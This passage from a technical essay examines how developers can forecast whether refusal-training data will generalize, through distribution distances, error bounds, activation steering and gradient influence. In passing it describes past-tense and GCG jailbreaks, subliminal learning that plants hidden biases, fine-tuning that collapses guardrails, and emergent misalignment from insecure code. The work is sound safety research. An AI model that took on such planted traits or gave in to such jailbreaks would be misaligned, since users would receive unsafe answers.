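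The similarity function must also capture whatever the model needs to learn. For refusals, this might be how a request hides its purpose, and topic or writing style may matter much less. Adding a persona changes a request's writing style but not its hidden purpose, so a text-embedding score is likely to rise without any gain in useful diversity.

A developer can check for this before training, as Wei and colleagues did for their coverage criteria. The developer makes three copies of the candidate data and adds the same number of prompts to each. The first copy gets rephrasings of existing prompts, the second gets existing prompts in new personas, and the third gets kinds of harm or ways of disguising requests that the data lacked. A useful score should rise clearly more for the third copy than for the other two. If it doesn't, the developer has no reason to trust its ranking of real drafts.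 Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the model may still fail to connect the new examples with the requests it later receives.

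## Measuring the distance between training data and traffic

Unlike a diversity score, a distribution distance takes the target into account, because it compares the candidate data with a sample of traffic. Researchers in domain adaptation, the study of models that are trained on one kind of data and used on another, have worked with such distances for about twenty years. They have a theorem that links distance to error, and their experiments, almost none of which concern refusals, show that the two are related, but only loosely.

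### Distances between two collections

Jensen–Shannon divergence usually compares the word frequencies of two datasets. It builds on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a distribution $Q$ describes data from a distribution $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence breaks down if $P$ includes a word that $Q$ lacks, which nearly always happens with real prompts. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

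$$D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The distance runs from 0 for datasets with identical word frequencies to 1 for datasets with no words in common. It doesn't account for word order, so it can miss a change in meaning that uses the same words.

The other common distances usually start from embeddings. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) converts each embedding $x$ into a longer list of features $\phi(x)$, averages the features over each dataset, and measures how far apart the averages are:

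$$\text{MMD} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\phi(y_j)\right\rVert$$

The user picks a formula called a kernel, which determines $\phi$ and therefore which differences count toward the distance. Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one collection into the other, where the work of moving some of the prompts is their share of the collection times the distance they move.

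To compute proxy A-distance, a developer trains a classifier to tell which collection a prompt came from. If it makes errors at a rate $e$ on equal numbers of prompts from each, the distance is

$$2(1 - 2e)$$

A classifier with an error rate of 5% gives $2(1 - 0.10) = 1.8$, close to the maximum of 2. One that is wrong half the time does no better than chance, and gives $2(1-1) = 0$. Published values aren't always on the same scale. For example, *Domain Divergences*, a survey of these measures by Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), leaves out the factor of 2.

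The measures can disagree a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with half of the training prompts at −1, half at +1, and all the traffic at 0.

| Measure | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the averages | 0 | Both collections average 0 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.60 | This kernel also responds to spread |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | Every prompt has to move by 1 |
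| Proxy A-distance, classifier with one cut-off | 1 | The best cut-off misplaces a quarter of the prompts |
| Proxy A-distance, classifier with two cut-offs | 2 | Two cut-offs separate the collections perfectly |

A reported distance therefore means little unless the report also names the kernel or classifier.

All these measures describe collections as wholes, so they are poorly suited to detecting rare failures. In the calculation in the first section, 2% of traffic had no close training example and caused 62% of the failures. Suppose the other 98% has exactly the same distribution as the training data. The best possible classifier can then recognise only the unfamiliar 2% as traffic, so its error rate is 49% and the proxy A-distance is 0.04, which a developer would probably read as a near-perfect match.

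Distances can also be large for irrelevant reasons. Safety datasets contain mainly short, single-turn exchanges, so a classifier might separate them from real conversations by length alone and give a distance near 2. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), a benchmark of AI-text detectors, matched human and machine answers by length to remove this shortcut. A developer can similarly compare harmful requests in the training data with harmful requests of similar length in traffic, one language or topic at a time.

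### Distances for single prompts

A developer may also want to know which individual prompts are unfamiliar. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a prompt's embedding $x$ is from the training average $\mu$, relative to how much the training data normally varies in that direction:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which measures the variation. In the invented case above, $\mu$ is 0 and the variance is 1, so every training prompt has a distance of 1 and every traffic prompt has a distance of 0. The traffic therefore looks more typical of the training data than the training prompts themselves. This can happen whenever a dataset contains several separate kinds of prompt, as safety datasets do. Distance to the nearest training example, which is also the basis of coverage, avoids this problem because it is 1 for the traffic and 0 for the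 training prompts.

Perplexity works on the text directly. Suppose a model reads a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives them the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, each based on the tokens before it. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text. Perplexity measures the text's distance from the safety data only if the scoring model has trained on that data. Otherwise it measures how unusual the wording is in general. Baidya and colleagues scored answers with five small models and found that the median perplexity of machine-written answers was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of human-written ones. A developer with synthetic safety prompts may therefore find that human traffic has higher perplexity than those prompts even when people are asking for the same things.

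Flags of this kind are somewhat useful in practice. When Feng and colleagues added distance-based detectors to their guard models, recall on unfamiliar failures rose from 39% to 45%.

### A bound on the error

The best-known theorem in this area comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns rules that give yes-or-no answers, so to apply it here one has to treat a language model as a rule for refusing or answering. Let $h$ be the rule the model learned, $\varepsilon_S(h)$ its error rate on the source (the training distribution) and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate on the target (the traffic). Then

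$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules the model could have learned. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest change, between source and target, in how often two rules in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves.

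The proof takes three steps:

1. On the target, the model errs at most as often as the best joint rule errs, plus how often the model and that rule disagree.
2. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence.
3. Their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound.

The divergence quantifies the "saferous" puzzle from the first section. The rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" give the same results on an English dataset. If 30% of target requests are harmful and in other languages, the rules differ on those requests, so the divergence is at least 0.6. Half of that, 0.3, is the extra error that the English-only rule would cause. The bound has to allow for that error because a language model could learn either rule.

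A developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled prompts, at least roughly, but computing $\lambda$ requires the right answers for the target prompts. Ben-David and colleagues expect $\lambda$ to be small in the cases their theory is meant for, such as spam filtering, where people generally agree on what counts as spam. People agree much less about what a model should refuse, and a forecast based on distance alone can't account for this disagreement.

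Suppose the training prompts and the traffic have identical distributions, but on 10% of prompts the safety data refuses requests that the developer's current policy allows. Every distance between the two distributions is 0. No rule can satisfy both sets of labels, so $\lambda$ is 10%, and a model that learns its training data perfectly will over-refuse on 10% of traffic. HH-RLHF has a milder version of this problem, since its labels often reward evasion. $\lambda$ can also be large if the rules work on embeddings that lose important information. If an embedding model gives nearly the same embedding to a question about killing a frozen program and one about killing a person, every simple rule will get one of them wrong.

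A developer can roughly estimate $\lambda$ by labelling a sample of traffic with the answers the model should give. This doesn't require a trained model, but someone has to settle the disputed cases.

Even when $\lambda$ is zero, the bound only limits the failure rate and doesn't predict it. For the earlier 98% and 2% split, the divergence is at most 0.04, so a source error of 0.5% gives a bound of $0.5\% + 2\% = 2.5\%$. The true failure rate in the first section ranged from 0.69% to 1.89%, depending on how the model handled the unfamiliar prompts, but the bound stays at 2.5% because it allows for failure on all of them. Of two draft datasets, the one with the higher bound could easily produce the safer model.

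In practice the bound is usually too loose to use at all. Estimating the divergence from $m$ unlabelled prompts in each collection adds another term, which holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of rules is. For straight-line rules on embeddings of 1,000 numbers, it is 1,001. With 100,000 prompts in each collection and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 2.0, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. A large language model is far more flexible than straight-line rules. Proxy A-distance doesn't solve the problem either. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, warns that its practical estimate of the distance does not give a valid upper bound, since a better classifier might have separated the data more cleanly.

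### How well distance predicts errors

Distances may still be useful for prediction even if the theorem can't supply the numbers. Kashyap and colleagues tested this in 2020 on the language tasks of the time. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one kind of text and tested it on others, in 130 combinations. The tasks were labelling parts of speech, finding names and judging whether a review was positive. The table shows how strongly some of their 12 measures correlated with the loss in performance:

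| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.48 accounts for about a quarter of the variation, and 0.71 for about half. It is a little surprising that word frequencies did so well compared with measures based on embeddings. Cosine distance, probably the most popular measure, was nearly useless on two of the three tasks.

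Their results also show that a symmetric distance, which is the same in both directions, can't predict when models will transfer better in one direction than the other. A model trained to find names in the CoNLL news dataset scored 0.90 on similar text but only 0.37 on Twitter posts. A model trained on the Twitter posts scored 0.50 on similar posts and 0.66 on CoNLL. Safety data might behave similarly, in that models trained on difficult jailbreaks might also handle plain requests, while models trained on plain requests might not handle jailbreaks.

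More recently, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained CodeBERT, a model for reading code, to tell functions with security vulnerabilities from their repaired versions (*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*). The two versions often differ by only a few characters, much as a harmful request can differ from a harmless one by a few words. The researchers sorted 1,690 test functions into ten equal groups by distance to the nearest training example. Accuracy was 83.4% in the closest group and 47.9% in the farthest. Guessing would give 50%.

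Distance was less informative than the 35-point drop suggests. Across individual functions, its rank correlation with error was only 0.157. Accuracy was unusually high in the closest group and averaged about 66% in the next two. So distance mostly identified functions that were very close to something in the training data, and was much less useful for predicting error on the rest.

The test data farthest from the training data was not the hardest for the model. Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, later than those in the training data, were the farthest away on average, and accuracy on them was 57.4%. Functions from unfamiliar software projects were closer, but accuracy on them was 51.7%. Ievtushenko and colleagues found that repaired code from these projects tended to be closer to vulnerable training examples than to repaired ones, so the model often wrongly flagged it as vulnerable. For a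 refusal model, the equivalent would be harmless requests that are close to harmful training prompts.

Baidya and colleagues found a correlation in the opposite direction. They trained five detectors on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on answers from five other language models. They measured how far each model's answers were from ChatGPT's using KL divergence, Wasserstein distance and a close relative of Wasserstein distance. On both sets of questions, the detectors tended to lose less accuracy when the answers were farther from ChatGPT's, with rank correlations between −0.30 and −0.44. One detector's AUROC fell by 0.085 on answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were the closest to ChatGPT's by KL divergence, but by only 0.053 on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, which were four times as far away.

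This is weak evidence for a true reversal. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, and even that test treated 25 combinations of detector and model as independent when there were only five distances to compare. Still, it is a reason not to assume that greater distance from the training data makes a case harder. A detector has to separate machine text from human text, and machine text can differ from ChatGPT's style without being more like human text. Similarly, a request can be unlike anything in the safety data because it is more blatantly harmful, which may make it easier for a model to refuse.

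### When similarity to later training data does harm

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, measured a different distance, between the safety data and the data that someone uses to fine-tune the model afterwards. Such fine-tuning can do great damage even when the data is harmless. In one of their early experiments, 100 harmless examples in list format, such as three tips for staying healthy, raised the share of unsafe answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 56%. They wanted to know whether some safety data produces refusals that last longer, and tested this as follows:

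1. They took 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and paired them with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers.
2. They computed each safety example's average cosine similarity to the later fine-tuning data, using activations from a chat model without safety training.
3. They selected the most similar examples, the least similar and a random set, with either 1,000 or 5,000 in each.
4. They trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus one of these sets.
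5. They fine-tuned the result on the later data and used a guard model to count unsafe answers to a fixed set of harmful prompts.

There were four later datasets: 100 of the list-format examples, 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, the general instruction dataset Alpaca, and SAMSum, which pairs chat conversations with summaries. These are the shares of unsafe answers:

| Later fine-tuning | All 7,774 | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 least similar | 1,000 most similar | 1,000 random | 1,000 least similar |
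|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Lists | 69.7% | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| Harmful answers | 64.0% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 76.7% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca | 32.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| SAMSum | 29.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |

The models were about equally safe before the later fine-tuning. Afterwards, the models trained on the least similar safety data were safer than those trained on the most similar in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was the harmful answers with 5,000 safety examples.

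The average advantage was only 2.6 percentage points. The scores move in steps of a third of a point, which implies a test of about 300 prompts, so the advantage is roughly eight answers. Hsiung and colleagues report differences of up to 10.33 points across all their experiments. Gaps were also larger in some cases where they mixed safety examples into the later fine-tuning as a defence. With 5,000 examples and Alpaca, for instance, 27.7% of answers were still unsafe for the most similar set and 17.3% for the least similar.

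The effect had the same direction in Llama-2-13B and two Gemma models from Google, which makes it more believable. But the versions being compared already differed in safety. Before any later fine-tuning, Llama-2-13B gave 16.7% unsafe answers when trained on the 5,000 most similar examples and 10.3% when trained on the least similar, so part of the least-similar version's later advantage may come from this initial difference.

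Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar data activates the same parts of the model, so later training overwrites the weights that produce refusals. In a test with the harmful answers, the model with the most similar safety data deteriorated slightly faster, giving 73.3% unsafe answers after five training steps compared with 70.3%. This fits their explanation, but they didn't examine which weights had changed.

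These results don't mean that safety data should be unlike traffic. Later fine-tuning changes the model's weights and a user's prompt doesn't, so the experiment measures how well refusals survive further training rather than how broadly they generalize to new prompts. The researchers also tested every model on the same harmful prompts and did not check whether safety data closer to those prompts worked better.

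The two aims could conflict for a company whose customers fine-tune its models on data that resembles ordinary traffic, because safety examples close to that traffic might transfer better but wear off sooner. Still, these results favour keeping the similar examples. Without added defences, training Llama-2-7B on all 7,774 examples left fewer unsafe answers than training on any of the subsets, and this held for all four later datasets.

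### How the embedding changes the answer

Apart from word-based measures and perplexity, every distance here depends on the embedding. The early experiment in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* is still one of the clearest examples. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three ways of turning the same text into numbers:

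| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Three million original features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 numbers | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Projection that aligns words with similar roles | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random projection made the two collections look almost as close as the aligned one did, but it did so by discarding information the program needed. Picking the embedding with the smallest distance is therefore a bad idea.

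The choice of layer also matters when the embeddings come from inside a model. Ievtushenko and colleagues tested how well distance separated familiar from unfamiliar code. CodeBERT's input layer gave an AUROC of 0.500, no better than guessing, while the third of its 12 later layers gave the best result, 0.739. Without whitening, which rescales embeddings so that a few directions don't dominate, the best AUROC was 0.710. Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.547, probably because the code formed many separate clusters. Averaging over the 100 nearest training examples, instead of using only the nearest, reduced the best score to 0.598.

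An embedding that mostly reflects topic may barely change when a harmful request is rephrased in the past tense, even though this small change has led some models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. As with the Swahili email in the previous section, the measured distance would be small and the forecast too optimistic.

Distances also stop being comparable when the embedding model changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, then added random noise to imitate a model update. The classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. The paper describes the noise as a shift of about one degree, but its formula for random noise adds it to each of roughly 900 numbers, which makes the shift closer to 30 degrees. The classifier is therefore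 less fragile than the paper's description suggests. Real updates may also behave differently from simulated noise. Still, a developer who switches embedding models should recompute every distance and choose any cut-off again.

The most direct way to choose an embedding is to test the candidates on an earlier model whose failures are known. With each candidate, the developer measures how far prompts are from that model's safety data, then keeps the embedding whose distances best separate the prompts the model failed on from those it handled well. This selects for the ability to predict failures, although a new model may fail on different prompts.

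A distance between datasets can't account for differences between models, whichever embedding is used to compute it. Two of the detectors that Baidya and colleagues tested, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, had been trained on the same ChatGPT answers. Both were then tested on the same set of answers to new questions, where ELECTRA's AUROC was between 0.910 and 0.968 and DeBERTa's was between 0.499 and 0.607.

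## Predicting from the untrained model's activations and gradients

A developer can account for such differences between models by running the candidate data through the model before training on it. This produces activations and gradients, and the gradients show how training on each example would change the weights.

Running the data through the model can also reveal things that readers would miss. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated text. For example, researchers tell one model that it loves pandas, have it continue lists of numbers, and train another model on the lists. The second model may then name the panda as its favourite animal more often. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues used four datasets of this kind, favouring pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan and the UK. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected the bias in any of them,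 even though GPT-4o's prompt explained subliminal learning.

Most of the evidence on these methods is about unwanted side effects like this one, with much less about training data meant to improve safety.

### Adding the data's average activations

Wang and colleagues' method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), imitates training by pushing the model's activations towards those that the dataset produces. It has three steps.

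First, run each of the $n$ training examples through the untrained model and record the activations $h_i^{(l)}$ at the last token, for every layer $l$. Average them over the dataset:

$$\bar{h}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

Second, give the same model a set of test questions. While it answers, add a scaled copy of the average to its activations $a^{(l)}$:

$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\bar{h}^{(l)}$$

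Third, count how often the altered model fails. For $m$ test answers, the forecast is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Phi_j$$

where $\Phi_j$ is 1 if a classifier judges answer $j$ to be unsafe and 0 otherwise. The idea is that the average contains a faint trace of whatever the data would teach, and that the scaling factor $\alpha$ makes the trace strong enough to affect the answers.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B with two sets of 100 harmless instructions and two sets of 6,000 programming examples, one with secure code and one with security flaws. They measured safety with 200 jailbreak prompts, sampling ten answers to each. These are the shares of unsafe answers:

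| Training data | Before training | MDF forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions that mention safety | 40.75% | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions that don't | 40.75% | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 44.85% | 45.40% |

MDF correctly forecast that all four datasets would make the model less safe. It also ranked the two instruction sets correctly, though it overstated the first increase by a factor of almost six and the second by a factor of almost three. Secure code reduced safety more than insecure code did. MDF forecast that order too, but its two forecasts were only 0.2 points apart, which is 4 answers out of 2,000.

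MDF's forecasts of the failure rate were wrong by 4.0 points on average, barely better than the 4.2 points from assuming that the rate would stay at 40.75% for every dataset. MDF also rated the instruction sets as more harmful than the code sets when the reverse was true, so the rank correlation across the four datasets is −0.6. Four datasets are too few to show that MDF ranks badly in general, but here it would have misled a developer choosing between drafts.

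The results also depend heavily on $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In their appendix, they describe the rule as taking the largest value at which the model still writes coherently. A developer could apply that rule in advance, but it favours extreme forecasts. With $\alpha = 1$, the forecasts for the two instruction sets would have been 43.25% and 46.90%, both within about two points of the actual rates. The reported forecasts use $\alpha = 2$. At $\alpha = 3$, the model broke down and the rates fell to 0.50% and 1.10%. It would be fairer to choose $\alpha$ using datasets with known outcomes and then keep it fixed for new ones.

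For the instructions that mention safety, subtracting the average (a negative $\alpha$) raised the unsafe rate to between 46% and 48%, about as much as adding it did, although it should have had roughly the opposite effect. This suggests that the forecast increase for that dataset came partly from disturbing the model, regardless of what the data contained. However, adding random vectors lowered the rate to 35.68%, so not every disturbance raises it.

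### Why the New York forecast failed

For the subliminal datasets, MDF forecast how often the model would name the favoured animal, place or leader. It forecast 25.8% for pandas and 13.0% for the UK, close to the actual rates of 30.0% and 11.2%. For Reagan, it forecast a rise from 9.4% to 22.0%, but the actual rate was 98.4%.

MDF forecast that training would raise the rate at which Qwen3-14B named New York from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. Training on a control dataset without the bias lowered it to 0.8%. The biased data may therefore have favoured New York slightly, while something common to both training runs nearly eliminated the preference.

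*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain this. It describes models that repeatedly named their favourite animal during training on data with no intended preference. The more often a model named an animal at the start, the more that rate fluctuated, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. A preference that starts at 75.8% is therefore hard to forecast from the content of the data alone. A well-trained model likewise refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests before its next round of safety training. It isn't known whether these refusals are equally unstable, but a developer could check by training the model on neutral data as a control.

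MDF is faster than fine-tuning. On one processor, it took about 450 seconds for Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds on the panda data and 1,708 on the New York data. Wang and colleagues estimate that MDF takes about a fifth as long as fine-tuning overall, and it took closer to a tenth as long for Gemma-3-12b. MDF also needs little data. With only four of the 8,747 Reagan examples, it predicted a rise, to 15.6% at $\alpha = 1$. But every example in that dataset carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues expect mixtures of biased and ordinary data to be harder.

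Real safety datasets deliberately mix refusals with helpful answers. MDF would average them and add the same vector to every test prompt, whereas good safety training changes how a model responds to some prompts but not others. Wang and colleagues didn't test MDF on data meant to make a model safer. Even their instructions that mention safety are ordinary requests, such as one to summarise why data security matters.

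### Projecting examples onto a trait

Instead of looking for any change, a developer can ask whether the data would push the model towards a particular trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a way of doing this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They find a direction $v$ in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. For a training prompt $x$ with the desired answer $y$, they then compute the projection difference:

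$$\Delta(x, y) = v \cdot \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

Here $y'$ is the untrained model's answer to the same prompt, and $a$ is the activation vector for a prompt and answer. A large positive value means the training answer is much more sycophantic than the model's own answer. The average over the dataset forecasts the direction in which training will move the model.

Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer can change which training answer ranks higher. Suppose one training answer has a projection of 3.0 and the model's own answer has 2.8, while for another prompt the projections are 2.0 and 0.5. The first training answer is more sycophantic, but the second would teach the model more because the difference is 1.5 instead of 0.2. DataRx works in nearly the same way, selecting safety examples by how much more clearly they refuse than the model's own answer does.

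The method assumes that $v$ still represents the same trait after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some support for this. It found that directions taken from early in OLMo 3's pretraining still changed the finished assistant's behaviour.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested whether projections identify the training examples that cause bad behaviour. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken solutions to maths problems. They scored every example, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model and measured how "evil" or sycophantic it had become. Projections worked well where the training topic was close to the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They were less reliable for the maths mistakes, where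 a simpler version that leaves out the model's own answer, called a vector filter, sometimes failed entirely.

Projections therefore did worst when the behaviour had to carry over to an unfamiliar subject, which is when a forecast would be most useful. They are still attractive for ordinary data because they are fast. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter and 142 with the projection difference, compared with 1,161 for a standard gradient method. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest in OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The model followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. Both scores are low, so the practical gain was small.

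*DataShield* (2026), a related method, addresses how training on harmless data can weaken refusals. It ranks examples by how far they shift the model along a direction associated with compliance. Training on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples weakened safety, while training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked helped preserve it.

Activations have also helped select safety training data. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studies reasoning models whose internal signs of refusal stay strong while they think about a harmful request, then drop sharply just before they answer. Training only on the 1.3% of safety examples with the largest drop brought attack success rates below 5%. But selecting examples with a language model gave comparable safety gains, so it is unclear how much the activations added.

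The closest test of MDF's approach on helpful data used math problems. Kang and colleagues took 20 directions from the activations of Llama3-8B and added each to the model's activations as it solved the problems. They also trained the model on examples selected for each direction. Scores with the added direction correlated with scores after training, with a coefficient of 0.68. This suggests altering activations can predict useful training effects as well as harmful ones, although nobody has shown that it works for refusals.

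### Following the gradient

Gradients come closer to simulating training. As the section on diversity explained for G-Vendi, a small training step on one example reduces the loss on another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. To turn this into a safety score, a researcher picks a target $z^*$, consisting of a harmful prompt and an unsafe answer, and computes for each training example $z$

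$$s(z) = \nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z^*)$$

A positive score means that training on $z$ makes the unsafe answer more likely. For example, if a model has only two weights and the target's gradient is $(1, 0)$, an example with the gradient $(0.8, 0.6)$ scores 0.8 and would make the model less safe, while one with the gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$ scores −0.6 and would make it safer. This score, called first-order influence, uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so it ignores how the slope changes during training. Full influence functions correct for the curvature of the loss but require much more compute.

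Kowal and colleagues showed that projection is a simplified form of the same calculation. Replace the unsafe answer with the activation along a trait direction, $v \cdot a$. The chain rule then gives

$$s(z) = v^\top J_{\text{test}}\, J_{\text{train}}^\top\, \nabla_a \ell(z)$$

where each $J$ describes how the activations on a prompt respond to changes in the weights. Two shortcuts lead to the projection difference:

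1. Replace the product $J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top$ with the identity matrix, leaving $v^\top \nabla_a \ell(z)$.
2. Treat the remaining gradient as proportional to the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer.

The first shortcut probably explains the trouble with maths. The product it replaces with the identity describes how much a change learned on one prompt affects another. Using the identity means assuming that the change carries over fully, so projection omits the part of the calculation that concerns generalization.

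### Filtering a million examples

Computing gradients for a large dataset used to be impractical. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced the cost by using only the last four blocks of layers in a small model and compressing each gradient. They applied this to Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 examples for general post-training, in four steps:

1. They computed a gradient for every example with Qwen3-0.6B, which took about an hour on eight processors.
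2. They did the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF.
3. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most aligned with the unsafe answers.
4. They trained three other models on the remainder, which they call SafeTulu.

They then attacked each model with GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | 20% removed by a language-model judge | SafeTulu |
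|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradients contained information that the judge missed. Over-refusal and general ability mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset. The scores also worked for models other than the one that produced them, which is useful to a developer who lacks the compute to calculate gradients in a very large model.

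The scores rank examples but don't give a failure rate, and the ranking was useful only up to a point. For Llama, removing 10% of the data lowered attack success to 33.7% and removing 20% lowered it to 30.3%, but removing 40% raised it again to 39%. Reddy and colleagues had to train the models to find the best cut-off. They suggest that past this point the filter discards data that supports safety. A score designed to find harmful side effects can evidently misjudge data that is meant to help, since even the 20% filter removed a one-line refusal of a request about illegal pornography.

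### Scores before and after the damage

Reddy and colleagues also tried a harder problem, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how well each one's gradient aligned with harmful answers to non-coding questions. The score separated the two kinds of code with an AUROC of 0.865 in a Mistral model already trained on the insecure code, but 0.431, which is worse than guessing, in the same model before that training. For a Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.604 after training and 0.552 before.

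The gradients therefore helped explain the misbehaviour afterwards but would hardly have helped predict it. Results from trained models need the same caution. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of the model's answers to general questions misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores and retraining lowered this to about 40%. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, while removing a random 20% made little difference. So examples that look equally bad can have quite different effects, but the scores came from a model that had already trained on them. The scores also worked best when they were computed with the same model that was being retrained.

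In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had more success with gradients computed before training. He measured how strongly Qwen2.5-14B preferred an aligned answer to a misaligned one on each of a set of unrelated questions, then computed how the first training step on a dataset would change this preference. The computed change had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change on each group of questions, even after 375 steps.

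But this forecast mostly identified questions on which any training easily shifted the model's answers. The score rated ordinary chat data as pushing the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code, so a developer using it to find the dangerous dataset would have picked the harmless one. The score did rate insecure code as about 7% worse than the same code presented as teaching material. But when a judge read the trained models' answers, 1.8% to 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

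Activations can also help identify which questions a model will answer harmfully after training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on test questions before training it on flawed data. These activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation across questions in how harmful the trained model's answers were. Fitting this relationship required scores from a trained model, so a developer would need at least one earlier training run. The predictions would help a developer decide which parts of a traffic sample to test most thoroughly, but they can't be used to choose between datasets.

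### Asking the model to predict itself

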